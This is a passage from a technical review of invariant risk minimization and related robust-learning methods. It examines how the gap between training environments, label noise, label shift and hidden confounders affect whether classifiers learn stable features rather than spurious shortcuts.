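| 0.10 and 0.20 | none | 0.1 | 0.15 | 92.7% | 91.0% | −1.7 points |

The first and third rows have the same gap, but raising the mean from 0.15 to 0.40 added 42 points to ERM's accuracy and 4 to IRMv1's. ERM still fell ten points short of the network trained on grey images, which reached 71.6%, so the weak colour cue still did some harm. Part of that harm may come from memorisation, since ERM fitted 81.5% of the training labels in the third row, more than the 75% that the best rule could get right on new images from the same environments.

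In the last row the gap is again 0.1, but there is no label noise to make shape unreliable. IRMv1 had no advantage over ERM, even after twenty times as many training steps, and both methods stayed below the grey model's 97.9%. A gap therefore helps most when the spurious feature is the better predictor on average, which is also when ERM does worst.

In slides for a workshop talk on the study, Choe and colleagues concede that if training examples are diverse enough, "then ERM could work just as well". This is true when the diversity weakens the average correlation, as in the third row, but it cannot be true in their main experiment, where a wider gap leaves the pooled correlation at 80%.

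### Three kinds of shortcut in text

Grunenwald and colleagues carried the design over to text. They asked whether it matters how a spurious correlation arises, and built three versions.

In the first, the label itself produces the shortcut. They inserted a meaningless word, such as "moon" or "sun", before common function words throughout each text, choosing the word to match the label at a set rate. Beforehand, they replaced 20% of the training labels at random so that the real content of the text would not dominate. This setup is the closest counterpart to the coloured digits.

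In the second version, a hidden variable influences both the label and the inserted word. Its influence on the label is the same in every environment, but the word copies the hidden variable with an error rate that differs between environments.

The third version leaves the texts unchanged but selects them so that a property they already have, such as length or a review's star rating, agrees with the label more often than in the full collection. Statisticians call this selection bias.

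In all three versions, the data distribution depends linearly on the quantity that varies between environments, as it does on the flip probability in the digits. In the third, for instance, each environment mixes texts that fit the pattern with texts that do not, and the share that fit varies. The proof above therefore still applies, and with two equally sized environments, widening the gap around a fixed centre does not change the pooled problem that ERM solves.

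The datasets were book reviews labelled as helpful or unhelpful, news articles on four topics, and plots of thrillers and romances. A fixed language model, DistilBERT, converted each text into 768 numbers, and ERM and IRMv1 each trained only a linear classifier on these numbers. The two methods can be compared directly because they have the same features and the same adjustable weights. The setup also favours IRMv1, since a linear classifier with so few inputs has little capacity to memorise the exceptions among 70,000 or more training texts. Grunenwald and colleagues acknowledge that IRM may behave differently when the whole language model is trained.

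For the gap sweep, they centred the agreement between shortcut and label on 85% in the first and third versions. A gap of 0.20, for example, means agreement of 75% in one environment and 95% in the other. They describe IRM as reducing to ERM at a gap of zero. Rescaling the predictions of ERM's best solution would not improve it, so when the environments are identical, its penalty is already zero in each. With even a small gap, IRM began to discard the shortcut, and its accuracy on test data with a reversed shortcut tended to rise as the gap widened. Widening the gap does not change ERM's pooled training distribution, so there is no reason to expect the same improvement from ERM.

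The sweep for the hidden-variable version may not hold the average strength fixed. It is centred on an error rate of 0.05, and the stated gaps run up to 0.18, but any gap above 0.10 would require a negative error rate in one environment. If Grunenwald and colleagues replaced negative values with zero, the widest pair would be 0 and 0.14, with a mean of 0.07 rather than 0.05.

The nine main comparisons use only one gap for each kind of shortcut. In the first and third versions, agreement was 70% in one training environment and 90% in the other. In the second, the copying error was 0.01 in one and 0.10 in the other. The shortcut was completely reversed in the test data. The table gives accuracy on this data for ERM, then for IRM.

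| Source of the shortcut | Book reviews | News articles | Film plots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label | 11.7% → 67.2% (+55.5) | 41.7% → 79.8% (+38.1) | 14.7% → 72.8% (+58.1) |
| Hidden variable | 50.1% → 63.8% (+13.7) | 24.4% → 69.9% (+45.5) | 62.2% → 69.1% (+6.9) |
| Selection | 54.4% → 72.1% (+17.7) | 75.6% → 83.6% (+8.0) | 20.9% → 70.1% (+49.2) |

IRM was better in all nine, by 6.9 to 58.1 points. On data resembling the training set it was worse in all nine, by 2.2 to 11.7 points, because it did not use a cue that still worked there.

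The size of these gains is little evidence of the gap's effect. Six of the nine comparisons have a gap of 0.2, but their gains range from 8.0 to 58.1 points. IRM's accuracy varies much less than ERM's, ranging from 64% to 84% while ERM's ranges from 12% to 76%. The large gains occur where ERM failed badly, and how badly it fails depends on the shortcut's average strength and on how easily the classifier can read the real signal.

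A further experiment with label noise supports this explanation. On the book reviews, with shortcuts produced by the label, raising the noise from zero to 25% lowered ERM's accuracy from 41% to 6%, while IRM's stayed between 67% and 68%. The noise made the text's real content less reliable but did not change the shortcut's agreement rates. As with the digits, IRM lost its advantage where the real signal was strong. On the news articles without label noise, ERM reached 81% and IRM, at its usual penalty weight, reached only 73%.

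The hidden-variable comparisons are the least secure of the nine. Grunenwald and colleagues chose the penalty weight in a preliminary search, using accuracy on reversed data, and that choice already favours IRM. Yet in that search ERM beat IRM on the hidden-variable shortcut at all four penalty weights, on all three datasets and at every noise level. On the book reviews with 20% label noise, ERM scored 75.2% and the best version of IRM 72.3%. In the main comparison, ERM scored only 50.1% on the same dataset. The search averaged over several shortcut strengths, which may explain some of the discrepancy, but its results contradict their statement that every version of IRM consistently outperformed ERM. The evidence is stronger for the other two kinds of shortcut, where the search and the main results mostly agree.

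### Two meanings of a worse training loss

In the informal argument for diverse environments, a feature whose usefulness varies is a worse predictor during training. "Worse" could mean a higher average loss on the pooled data, or a higher value of an objective that penalises differences between environments. When the average strength of the spurious feature is fixed, the size of the gap never changes the pooled loss, but it does change the penalised objective.

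Arjovsky and colleagues intended the second meaning when they proposed IRM. Choe and colleagues' digit experiment supports the claim in this sense, and so do the text sweeps for shortcuts produced by labels or by selection. These results do not support the claim that the gap itself improves ordinary training.

Zheng and Teng's results for ERM support the first meaning, because the lower average strength is enough to explain them. Their results for IRM are harder to interpret. The wider gap increased the penalty on colour, which could have helped, but the lower average may also have helped indirectly. Chen and colleagues find that IRMv1 mostly reuses features that ERM has already learned and can't learn new ones by itself. A network that starts with ERM training on data where colour predicts the label less well may therefore have a better representation of shape for IRMv1 to use.

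Neither fixed-average study shows that a wider gap helps every method that compares environments. Both main designs add substantial label noise, so the spurious feature remains useful for predicting the label. In the two-bit example of Kamath and colleagues, where shape is more reliable, a wider gap at a fixed average moves IRMv1 towards a solution that relies more on colour than ERM's does.

### Separating the gap from the average

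An experiment could separate the two influences by changing only the environment labels. The experimenter would divide 50,000 coloured digits, 10,000 of which have a misleading colour, into two equal halves. Putting 5,000 of the misleading images in each half gives flip probabilities of 0.2 and 0.2. A split of 2,500 and 7,500 gives 0.1 and 0.3, and putting all 10,000 in one half gives 0 and 0.4. To keep shape equally reliable in both halves, the experimenter has to choose which misleading images go in each half at random within each class, and separately for images whose shape matches the label and those whose shape doesn't.

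ERM would then train on the same images at every gap, so one set of ERM runs would serve for all of them. If IRMv1, V-REx or Group DRO changed with the gap, the cause could only be the way the images were assigned to environments. Repeating the procedure with other numbers of misleading images would vary the average. The arithmetic makes definite predictions for two of the methods, assuming that shape is wrong on 25% of images:

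| Mean flip probability | Widest possible gap | Cue that ERM favours | Group DRO favours shape if the gap is |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 0.3 | colour | above 0.2 |
| 0.20 | 0.4 | colour | above 0.1 |
| 0.25 | 0.5 | neither | above 0 |
| 0.40 | 0.8 | shape | any size |

For V-REx, doubling the gap has the same effect on the ideal objective as quadrupling the penalty weight. The experimenter should therefore run each gap twice, once with a constant weight and once with the weight adjusted to keep its product with the squared gap constant. If the advantage of a wide gap disappears in the second case, a larger penalty weight would have worked just as well. If some of it remains, the wide gap is also making training easier or less noisy. Every method should have the same number of ordinary training steps before its penalty takes effect. A network trained on grey images would show the best accuracy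 to expect from shape.

A much smaller addition, the narrow pair 0.25 and 0.35, would clarify Zheng and Teng's comparison because it has the same mean, 0.3, as their wide pair, 0.1 and 0.5. ERM should score about the same with either pair, close to the 49.5% they measured. IRM scored 57.4% with the wide pair and 15.2% with the original pair, 0.1 and 0.2. If IRM also reached about 57% at 0.25 and 0.35, the spurious feature's lower average strength would account for the whole improvement. If it scored well below that, the difference would show how much the wider gap had added.

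## How much variation is needed, in which directions and with how much data

The fixed-average experiments show that IRMv1 can benefit from a wider gap, but not how wide the gap must be or how many of the spurious features must vary. With unlimited data, any gap above zero can in principle reveal an unstable feature, but in a finite training set a small gap can look just like sampling noise.

### How much data ERM and IRM need

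Ahuja, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?*, compare the two methods by sample complexity, the number of examples that is enough to bring a method close to its own ideal solution. For a choice among $|\mathcal H|$ candidate models with failure probability $\delta$, their bounds are

$$n_{\text{ERM}} = \frac{8L^2}{\nu^2}\log\frac{2|\mathcal H|}{\delta}, \qquad n_{\text{IRM}} = \frac{16L'^4}{\epsilon^2}\log\frac{2|\mathcal H|}{\delta}$$

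Here $L$ is an upper limit on the loss, and $L'$ is an upper limit on the gradient that IRMv1 penalises. The tolerances are $\nu$, the excess loss one accepts from ERM, and $\epsilon$, the largest average penalty one accepts from IRM.

The IRM bound applies when the spurious feature is an effect of the label or shares a hidden cause with it. In those cases, more data bring ERM closer to a predictor that uses the spurious feature. For linear and polynomial models, IRM comes within a distance of order $\sqrt\epsilon$ of the ideal invariant predictor. Halving that distance means dividing $\epsilon$ by four, which multiplies the required data by 16. The guarantee also requires on the order of $d^p$ environments for a polynomial of degree $p$ in $d$ inputs.

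ERM and IRM have the same target and need similar amounts of data when the relation between the whole input and the label is the same in every environment, a condition statisticians call covariate shift. Ahuja and colleagues built a version of the coloured digits with this property, in which the selection of images creates the correlation between colour and label, and found that neither method was clearly better. In versions where colour depends on the label, on a hidden variable, or on both, IRM did much better, and ERM did badly however much data it had.

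The result for selection seems to conflict with the text experiments of Grunenwald and colleagues, where IRM beat ERM by 8 to 49 points on selected data. The results probably differ because the invariant features determine the label fully in one case and only partly in the other. In slides for the paper, Ahuja makes the label an exact function of those features, so colour adds no information about the label beyond what shape provides. The words of a book review don't fully determine whether readers found it helpful, so a shortcut can still help predict the label after selection.

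The gap affects both bounds only through $\epsilon$. To exclude a predictor that uses only colour, $\epsilon$ must be smaller than that predictor's penalty, which is proportional to the square of the gap. The bound therefore grows as $1/\text{gap}^4$. With flip probabilities of 0.15 and 0.25, the penalty is 0.0048. Even with only two candidate models and a 5% chance of failure, the bound is more than four million images. IRMv1 did well with 50,000 images on the original digits, which have the same gap. The bound guarantees success but is a poor estimate of the data a method needs, partly because it relies on a cautious estimate of the squared gradient.

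### A large gap in one feature can leave another undetected

Zhou and colleagues make the gap an explicit part of the theory. In the case they analyse most fully, the target depends on $k$ of the $d$ input dimensions, and the other $d-k$ are noisy copies of the target:

$$Y = w^\top X_{\text{inv}} + \varepsilon, \qquad X_{\text{sp}}^e = \mu^e\, Y + \eta^e$$

The vector $\mu^e$ has one coefficient per spurious feature, and each coefficient sets how strongly its feature follows the target in environment $e$. The invariant features and the noise in the copies have variance 1. In this model, the separation parameter $\gamma$ is the largest difference between environments in any single coefficient.

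Because $\gamma$ measures only the feature that changes most, it can be large even when another spurious feature does not change at all. Suppose that a model predicts a number, instead of a class, from an animal's shape, the grass and a fence. Grass has a coefficient of 1.0 in one country and 0.2 in the other, so $\gamma$ is 0.8. The fence has a coefficient of 0.5 in both. If shape and the noise in the target each have variance 1, shape alone predicts the target with a mean squared error of 1. The combination $0.8\times\text{shape} + 0.4\times\text{fence}$ has an error of 0.8 in both countries and passes every test of invariance, and it would still pass if the gap for grass were ten times wider. If the fence's coefficient changes to −0.5 in a third country, the error there is 1.76.

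Zhou and colleagues therefore add an environment-difference matrix:

$$\mathcal F = \sum_{e<e'} (\mu^e-\mu^{e'})(\mu^e-\mu^{e'})^\top$$

The weights $u$ define a combination of the spurious features and are scaled so that their squares sum to 1. The number $u^\top\mathcal F u$ is the sum of the squared differences in that combination's coefficient over all pairs of environments. The smallest eigenvalue of $\mathcal F$ is this sum for the combination whose coefficient changes least. If it is zero, some combination has the same coefficient in every environment. In each row below, $\gamma$ is 0.8.

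| Coefficients of grass and fence in each environment | Smallest eigenvalue | What the comparison misses |
|---|---|---|
| (1.0, 0.5), (0.2, 0.5) | 0 | the fence |
| (1.0, 0.2), (0.2, 1.0) | 0 | the sum of grass and fence |
| (1.0, 0.5), (0.2, 0.5), (0.2, 0.6) | 0.015 | nothing, but the fence barely changes |
| (1.0, 0.5), (0.2, 0.5), (0.2, 1.3) | 0.64 | nothing |

Barring exceptional coincidences in the parameters, the invariant features in this model are identifiable if the smallest eigenvalue is above zero. That requires at least $d-k+1$ environments, one more than the number of spurious dimensions. Rosenfeld and colleagues found the same threshold for IRM. With 20 features, four of them invariant, the minimum is 17 environments.

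Zhou and colleagues call the condition sufficient and say that fewer environments can be enough if the variation has a simpler structure. But under their criterion, the condition is also necessary unless some extra restriction is added. If a combination of spurious features has the same coefficient in every environment, it can replace an invariant feature, and the new set predicts the target equally well in every environment. Restricting the candidates can remove this problem. For example, in the table's second row, a method that can only accept or reject measured features one at a time would reject both grass and fence and never test their sum.

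In another respect, the condition is stricter than safe prediction requires. A feature that is pure noise in every environment always has a coefficient of zero, so it also makes the smallest eigenvalue zero. The criterion can't distinguish it from an invariant feature, because neither feature's relation to the target changes between environments. Images contain a lot of such noise, and most of it is harmless.

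When no coefficient varies, the environments are identical, and Zhou and colleagues describe the invariant features as unidentifiable. That is true of their criterion, but the exact model contains other information. Write $\Sigma$ for the covariance matrix of the inputs, $c$ for their covariances with the target, and $w$ for the invariant weights, with zeros for the spurious features. Then, in any single environment,

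$$ww^\top = cc^\top - \mathrm{Var}(Y)\,(\Sigma - I)$$

A statistician who knew that the model was exactly right could therefore recover the invariant predictor from one environment. But the formula depends on every variance the model fixes at 1, and nobody knows those variances for real data, so in practice recovering the predictor still requires differences between environments.

### The cost of a smaller gap

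For this model, Zhou and colleagues derive a critical number of examples per environment, where $|\mathcal E|$ is the number of environments and $C$ a constant:

$$n^* = C\,\frac{k(d-k)}{|\mathcal E|\,\gamma^2}$$

According to the theorem, some estimator succeeds well above $n^*$, and its error shrinks as the data grow, but every estimator has a large error in the worst case well below $n^*$. The theorem assumes that the smallest eigenvalue of $\mathcal F$ is at least a fixed multiple of $\gamma^2$, so every spurious direction has to vary, not just the one that varies most.

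Halving the gap between training environments quadruples the number of examples needed from each. If 1,000 examples per environment are enough at a gap of 0.8, then 4,000 are needed at 0.4, 16,000 at 0.2 and 64,000 at 0.1. This is because detecting a difference half as large requires half the sampling error, and the sampling error of an estimated coefficient falls only with the square root of the number of examples.

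If the directions vary unequally, the smallest eigenvalue replaces $\gamma^2$. The last two rows of the table of coefficients have the same $\gamma$, but by this rule the case where the fence barely changes needs about 43 times as much data as the other. At a given $\gamma$, the total number of examples needed is the same however many environments they come from, so the formula also gives little reason to collect more environments of the same kind.

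The claim about every estimator is too strong, at least when there is one invariant feature, because the covariance formula above recovers that feature without using differences between environments. Its accuracy therefore does not depend on $\gamma$. The factor $1/\gamma^2$ is better understood as a consequence of relying on those differences alone, as ICP, IRM and V-REx do. This reliance limits how far a larger penalty weight can replace a wider gap, because the weight also multiplies the noise in the estimated losses.

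Detection takes much less data when someone has already measured the relevant feature. Suppose one knows that colour is the feature to check in the coloured digits, and wants the difference in flip probability between environments to be three times its standard error. With a mean flip probability of 0.2, a gap of 0.1 requires about 280 images per environment and a gap of 0.05 about 1,150. Choe and colleagues had 25,000 per environment, far more than either gap requires.

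Zhou and colleagues have a similar result for lists of measured features. If the range of each feature's correlation with the target separates the invariant features from the spurious ones by a margin $\Delta$, simple screening works with a number of examples proportional to $\log(d|\mathcal E|)/\Delta^2$. This number still scales with $1/\Delta^2$, but now grows only logarithmically with the number of features $d$.

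### When the invariant feature is hard to compute

Even with enough variation and data, learning may fail if no practical algorithm can find the invariant feature. Zhou and colleagues construct such a case from a prediction problem with many inputs, where the target depends on a single combination of a few of them. They assume that no algorithm can find this combination in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input size. They then add a spurious feature, a noisy copy of the target whose coefficient differs between environments. Exhaustive search finds the invariant combination from a moderate number of examples but takes exponential time, and no polynomial-time method can find it if the assumption holds. The result needs only two environments, and the gap between them can be large.

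The difficulty here is finding the combination that forms the stable feature, and a wider gap between environments would not make that easier. It would only make the added, unstable feature more obvious. The original inputs have the same distribution in every environment, and a simple check of covariances already exposes the added feature. A learner told to ignore that feature would still face exactly the same search. The theorem therefore describes a situation where a method can tell which feature is unstable but has nothing better to use instead.

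The assumption is also strong. Zhou and colleagues do not derive it from a known hard problem, and they point out that some simple versions of the task are easy. If the inputs and target were jointly Gaussian, as in their statistical theory, ordinary least squares would find the combination quickly. The hard cases must therefore be nonlinear or non-Gaussian, but the paper gives no concrete example.

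It is motivated by the planted clique conjecture, which starts from a random graph on $m$ vertices where each pair is connected with probability one half. A clique is then planted by choosing a set of vertices and connecting all of them to one another. The conjecture is that no polynomial-time algorithm can find the clique if it is much smaller than $\sqrt m$. This concerns typical random graphs, whereas most hardness assumptions concern the worst possible input.

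The planted clique conjecture has not been refuted. *Improved polynomial-time algorithms for detecting and recovering planted* $\Theta(\sqrt n)$*-cliques* (2026) reports that decades of work have produced no polynomial-time algorithm for smaller cliques, and that several restricted families of algorithms provably fail. Ghosal, Hair and colleagues (2026), in *Using the Planted Clique Conjecture for Cryptography*, base a public-key encryption scheme partly on a stronger form of the conjecture.

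The planted clique conjecture is a different assumption from the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which OpenAI refuted in October 2026. That hypothesis was that the logic problem 3-SAT requires time $2^{cn}$ for some positive $c$, where $n$ is the number of variables, as Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) explains. The new algorithm takes time $2^{O(n\log\log n/\sqrt{\log n})}$, which is less than that but still far more than polynomial. A much faster method already exists for planted cliques. Trying all groups of a few times $\log m$ vertices detects the clique in about $m^{O(\log m)}$ steps, and the conjecture is only that nobody can reduce this to a polynomial. A proof of the conjecture would also show that P differs from NP, which was still an open question in December, according to Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026).

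### What the experiments varied

In synthetic experiments, Zhou and colleagues tested whether algorithms could pick out the invariant features from a list, usually one with four invariant features out of 20. When they raised the separation from 0.1 to 0.6, the share of invariant features among those selected rose from 0.20 to 1.00. With four invariant features out of 20, random selection would also score 0.20 on average, so the algorithm had apparently learned nothing at a separation of 0.1.

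They also varied other quantities one at a time. Raising the sample size from 200 to 2,000 improved the score from 0.70 to 1.00, and a tenfold increase in the signal-to-noise ratio improved it from 0.75 to 0.93. These gains do not show that diversity matters more than data, because the starting points differ. According to the theory's formula, raising the separation from 0.1 to 0.6 is equivalent to having 36 times as much data, but they increased the data only tenfold.

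The usual setup had four environments, although the eigenvalue condition requires 17 for 16 spurious features. Selection could still succeed because the algorithms chose among separate features and did not have to reject every possible combination of them. The best fast method needed up to 27 times as much data as exhaustive search. But this experiment doesn't test the computational barrier, because 20 features give only 4,845 sets of four, which a computer can check easily.

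The experiments on image datasets compare a "low diversity" setting with a "high diversity" one. These are the accuracies in the worst group:

| Dataset | Method | Low diversity | High diversity | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ColoredMNIST | ERM | 54% | 76% | 22 points |
| ColoredMNIST | IRM | 61% | 84% | 23 points |
| CelebA | ERM | 76% | 89% | 13 points |
| CelebA | IRM | 82% | 90% | 8 points |
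| CelebA | Group DRO | 85% | 91% | 6 points |
| Waterbirds | ERM | 68% | 84% | 16 points |
| Waterbirds | IRM | 74% | 86% | 12 points |
| Waterbirds | Group DRO | 79% | 87% | 8 points |

For ColoredMNIST, the gap between the environments' flip probabilities is zero at low diversity and 0.8 at high diversity. The appendix gives these gaps but not the flip probabilities or their averages. If two environments of equal size differ by 0.8, their average flip probability must be between 0.4 and 0.6, so colour was almost useless on the pooled data in the high-diversity setting. Colour must have been useful at a gap of zero, because ERM's worst-group accuracy was only 54%. The average strength of the colour correlation therefore almost certainly fell as the gap widened, unlike in the designs that hold the average fixed.

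The similar gains for ERM and IRM support this explanation. IRM's lead over ERM in the worst group was 7 points with no gap between environments and 8 points at a gap of 0.8. If IRM had been using the difference between environments, its lead should have grown more as the gap widened. IRM had no difference to use when the environments were identical, so some other effect of the penalty or the training settings presumably produced most of the lead.

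For CelebA and Waterbirds, Zhou and colleagues created the "high diversity" setting by lowering what they call the shared spurious bias from 0.9 to 0.0, not by widening the gap between environments. They acknowledge that this bias is only a stand-in for their separation parameter. If it is the same in all environments, as "shared" suggests, there may have been no gap in either setting. ERM gained most on both datasets, and Group DRO's lead over it shrank from 9 points to 2 on CelebA and from 11 to 3 on Waterbirds. Removing a spurious correlation from the training data should have this effect, since it leaves the specialised methods with little to correct.

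Zhou and colleagues also propose a check that practitioners can run before choosing a method. They train a model by ERM, measure how strongly each internal feature correlates with the label in each environment, and calculate the range of that correlation across environments. The median of these ranges estimates the diversity. In the image experiments, the estimate was higher in every high-diversity setting, for instance 0.45 compared with 0.12 on ColoredMNIST. If the estimate is low, they recommend looking for different environments before collecting more data from similar ones. But a high median does not rule out a feature like the fence, whose correlation with the label is the same in every training environment. To find such a feature, one would have to look at the predictive features whose correlations vary least, and use knowledge of the subject to judge whether each is stable for a good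 reason.

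## What happens when widening the gap also changes the relation worth learning

The informal argument for diverse environments assumes that only the spurious relation varies. This is true of the coloured digits because the experimenter changes the flip probability of colour and leaves the label noise at 25% everywhere. Researchers cannot control hospitals or countries in this way, and a more distant source of data usually differs in several ways at once. Its labels may contain more mistakes, the disease may be rarer there, or its doctors may define the disease differently. Any of these differences can change the relation between the invariant features and the label, and a method that selects stable relations may then discard the one worth learning.

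### Unequal label noise

Choe and colleagues tested this by varying the reliability of shape. They fixed colour's flip probabilities at 0.2 and 0.1, kept the average label noise at 25%, and moved the two environments' noise levels apart in steps of 0.01. At a noise gap of 0.1, shape does not match the label on 20% of images in one environment and 30% in the other.

IRMv1 scored 66.2% in the reversed environment when the noise levels were equal and 70.4% when they differed by 0.05. At a noise gap of 0.1, where shape and colour vary equally, its accuracy was close to the 50% expected from random guessing. At larger gaps, its accuracy fell towards that of ERM, which relied on colour at every noise gap. IRMv1 therefore relies on whichever cue varies less, and its objective does not identify colour as the spurious one.

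Choe and colleagues suggest that when the gaps are equal, the network either discards both cues or weights them equally. Equal weights, with ties broken at random, would give only 42.5% accuracy, because in the reversed environment both cues are wrong three times as often as both are right. Discarding both fits the result slightly better.

If this pattern holds elsewhere, widening the gap in the spurious feature helps only if that gap ends up wider than the gap in the invariant feature. A new hospital that raises the spurious feature's gap from 0.1 to 0.3 and the invariant feature's gap from 0 to 0.05 should help. If it raises the invariant feature's gap to 0.4 instead, IRMv1 should rely more on the spurious feature than on the invariant one.

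Arjovsky and colleagues predicted that approximately invariant data would give an approximately invariant solution. The result at 0.05 agrees with this. But with a penalty weight of 10,000, a rule that uses only shape does worse on the IRMv1 objective than one that always predicts 50% once the noise gap exceeds about 0.007. The trained networks presumably kept using shape even so because a few hundred training steps left them far from the minimum.

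Group DRO has a different problem, because noisy labels raise an environment's loss whatever the model does. In an experiment in *Robustness, Evaluation and Adaptation of Machine Learning Models in the Wild* (2023), one of three environments had 20% of its labels flipped, and Group DRO ended up training on that environment alone.

*Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift* (Agarwal and Zhang, 2022) gives a small example of the same behaviour. The task is to estimate a mean under squared loss, and the only candidate estimates are 0.3 and 0.6. One environment always produces 0.1. The other produces 0 or 1 with equal probability, so its mean is 0.5 and its noise alone adds 0.25 to the expected loss.

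| Estimate | Loss, constant environment | Loss, noisy environment | Largest loss | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.04 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.03 |
| 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.21 |

Minimising the largest loss selects 0.6, which is barely better in the noisy environment and much worse in the other. Agarwal and Zhang propose minimising the largest regret instead, where regret is the loss minus the lowest loss that any candidate achieves in that environment. This selects 0.3. They also construct a case where minimising the largest regret selects the worse candidate, which has a loss of 0.9 in one environment and only a slightly lower loss than the alternative in the other.

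### Unequal class proportions

Class proportions can cause trouble even when every label is correct. Suppose that the label causes the features, as a disease causes shadows on an X-ray. The distribution of features given the label, $P(X\mid Y)$, may then be the same at every hospital, but a classifier has to predict in the opposite direction. By Bayes' rule,

$$\frac{P^e(Y=1\mid X)}{P^e(Y=0\mid X)} = \frac{P(X\mid Y=1)}{P(X\mid Y=0)}\cdot\frac{P^e(Y=1)}{P^e(Y=0)}$$

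The last factor is the ratio of sick to healthy patients in environment $e$. A change in this ratio between environments is called label shift, and it changes the best prediction for the same X-ray.

Suppose a shadow appears on the X-rays of 80% of sick patients and 10% of healthy ones at every hospital. Where 20% of patients are sick, a patient with a shadow has a 67% chance of having the disease. Where only 2% are sick, the chance is 14%. The shadow is invariant in the sense that it has the same distribution given the label, but not in IRM's sense, which requires the same expected label given the feature. Using another symptom would not help, because a change in prevalence multiplies the odds of disease by the same factor for every X-ray. Only a feature that determines the diagnosis with certainty would be unaffected.

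Resampling each hospital's data to contain equal numbers of sick and healthy patients can restore the invariance. In the resampled data, the shadow indicates an 89% chance of disease at both hospitals. To use the model at a new hospital, someone has to supply that hospital's disease rate and adjust the predictions to match.

Unequal class proportions are less of a problem when the features cause the label. If one website has better-written book reviews than another, more of its reviews will be helpful, but a review of a given quality can be equally likely to be helpful on both. Grunenwald and colleagues make this distinction, and they kept the class proportions equal in all their environments. IRM's success on their film plots, where they treat the genre as the cause of the text, therefore doesn't show whether IRM works under label shift.

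### A hidden common cause

Grunenwald and colleagues also distinguish three ways environments can differ when a hidden variable influences both the label and a shortcut. They can differ in how accurately the shortcut reflects the hidden variable, how strongly the hidden variable affects the label, or how common the hidden variable is. The main experiments vary only the shortcut's accuracy.

A made-up example shows why the distinction matters. Each text starts with a 50% chance of a positive label. Favourable content raises that chance by 20 percentage points, and unfavourable content lowers it by 20. A hidden variable, independent of the content and equally often high or low, adds another 20 points when high and subtracts 20 when low. The presence of an inserted word indicates that the hidden variable is high, and its absence indicates that it is low, but this indication is wrong 10% of the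 time.

| Environment | Positive label, given favourable content | Positive label, given the word |
|---|---|---|
| As described | 70% | 66% |
| The word misleads 30% of the time | 70% | 58% |
| The hidden variable adds or subtracts only 10 points | 70% | 58% |
| The hidden variable is high in 90% of texts | 86% | 70% |

When the accuracy of the word changes, the content remains a stable predictor, so there is a stable relation for IRM to learn. Neither the word nor the content is a stable predictor when the hidden variable becomes more common. Grunenwald and colleagues point out that the causal mechanism has not changed in that case. But the model's inputs don't include the hidden variable, so the best prediction from those inputs may still change.

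They say that when the strength of the hidden variable's effect changes, no stable relation remains, so IRM systematically fails. The third row is a counterexample. It violates their condition that the label's dependence on its causes stays fixed, but the hidden variable's effects cancel on average, so the content predicts the label equally well in both environments. The cancellation depends on the hidden variable being evenly split and unrelated to the content, which we could hardly count on in real text.

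### Losing useful features

Requiring strict invariance also discards features that are useful but not perfectly stable. *Learning Optimal Features via Partial Invariance* (Choraria, Ferwana and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which the target has two causes, $y = x_1 + c_e x_2 + \varepsilon$, where $c_e$ is $+1$ in some environments and $-1$ in others. IRM has to drop $x_2$, which raises the squared error from 1 to 2 if $x_1$, $x_2$ and the noise each have variance 1. Training only on environments where $c_e$ has the same sign makes $x_2$ invariant again, and IRM can still reject a noisy copy of the target.

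Their method, P-IRM, accordingly applies the invariance condition to a subset of environments close to the intended use. They tested it on house prices, treating each decade of construction from 1910 to 1970 as a training environment and predicting prices for houses built from 1970 to 2010. Lower errors are better:

| Method | Training decades | Average squared error | Worst decade |
|---|---|---|---|
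| ERM | 1910–1970 | 0.475 | 1.037 |
| IRM | 1910–1970 | 0.522 | 1.129 |
| ERM | 1930–1970 | 0.431 | 0.963 |
| P-IRM | 1930–1970 | 0.427 | 0.873 |

When Choraria and colleagues removed the two oldest decades, both methods improved, IRM by about twice as much as ERM, even though the remaining environments were fewer and less varied. With the narrower range, the two methods were nearly equal on average, and P-IRM had a clear advantage only in the worst decade. They describe a trade-off in which each additional environment can reduce the set of features a model may use. Their approach requires some information, such as a date, about which environments resemble the target.

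Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *DivIL*, use the term over-invariance for a different loss of information. A model keeps only part of the invariant information because that part is enough to predict the training labels, but the missing part matters in the test data. For instance, a classifier might recognise cows by their horns alone and fail on a hornless breed, although the rest of the animal is also a legitimate cue.

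Their remedy adds a contrastive loss, which draws together the representations of two altered versions of the same example and pushes different examples apart. This loss favours retaining details that are not needed to predict the label. They also set part of each representation to zero while computing this loss.

On coloured digits the gains were small: IRM rose from 65.3% to 66.4%, V-REx from 67.1% to 67.5%, and Fishr, which matches gradients between environments, from 69.18% to 69.25%. All are within the variation between runs. The gains were larger on other tasks. In one experiment on artificial graphs (networks of linked nodes), DivIL raised the accuracy of an existing invariance method from 59.6% to 66.9%, although results varied by several points between runs. On a language task, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, ERM scored 54.7% on text from unfamiliar genres, IRM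 55.5% and DivIL 59.2%. But the contrastive loss without an invariance term reached 57.1%, so more than half of the gain over ERM does not depend on repairing an invariance penalty.

The direct evidence for over-invariance is also weak. Wang and colleagues trained IRMv1 and V-REx on synthetic data with eight invariant features and found that the networks responded to some more strongly than others. They show no comparable measurement for ERM, so the penalties may not have caused the difference. They also treat the features with the largest variance as the most important, but all eight have the same class averages, so those features are the least informative.

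The two kinds of loss require opposite changes to the training data. Adding an environment full of hornless cows would expose a model that recognises cows only by their horns, but adding one where a useful feature relates differently to the label makes IRM more likely to discard that feature.

### A new source as a new shortcut

Adding a dataset can also create a spurious feature that neither dataset contained alone. In *When More is Less*, Compton, Zhang and colleagues (2023) trained networks on four public collections of chest X-rays, each from a different hospital system. For nine diagnostic labels, they compared training on one hospital with training on two, and tested both networks on images from the same two hospitals. They scored each network by its lowest accuracy across four groups, the sick and the healthy patients at each hospital.

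Adding the second hospital lowered this accuracy in 43% of the comparisons (47 of 108), even though it made the training data more like the test data. When Compton and colleagues kept the total number of images constant, the share rose to 51%.

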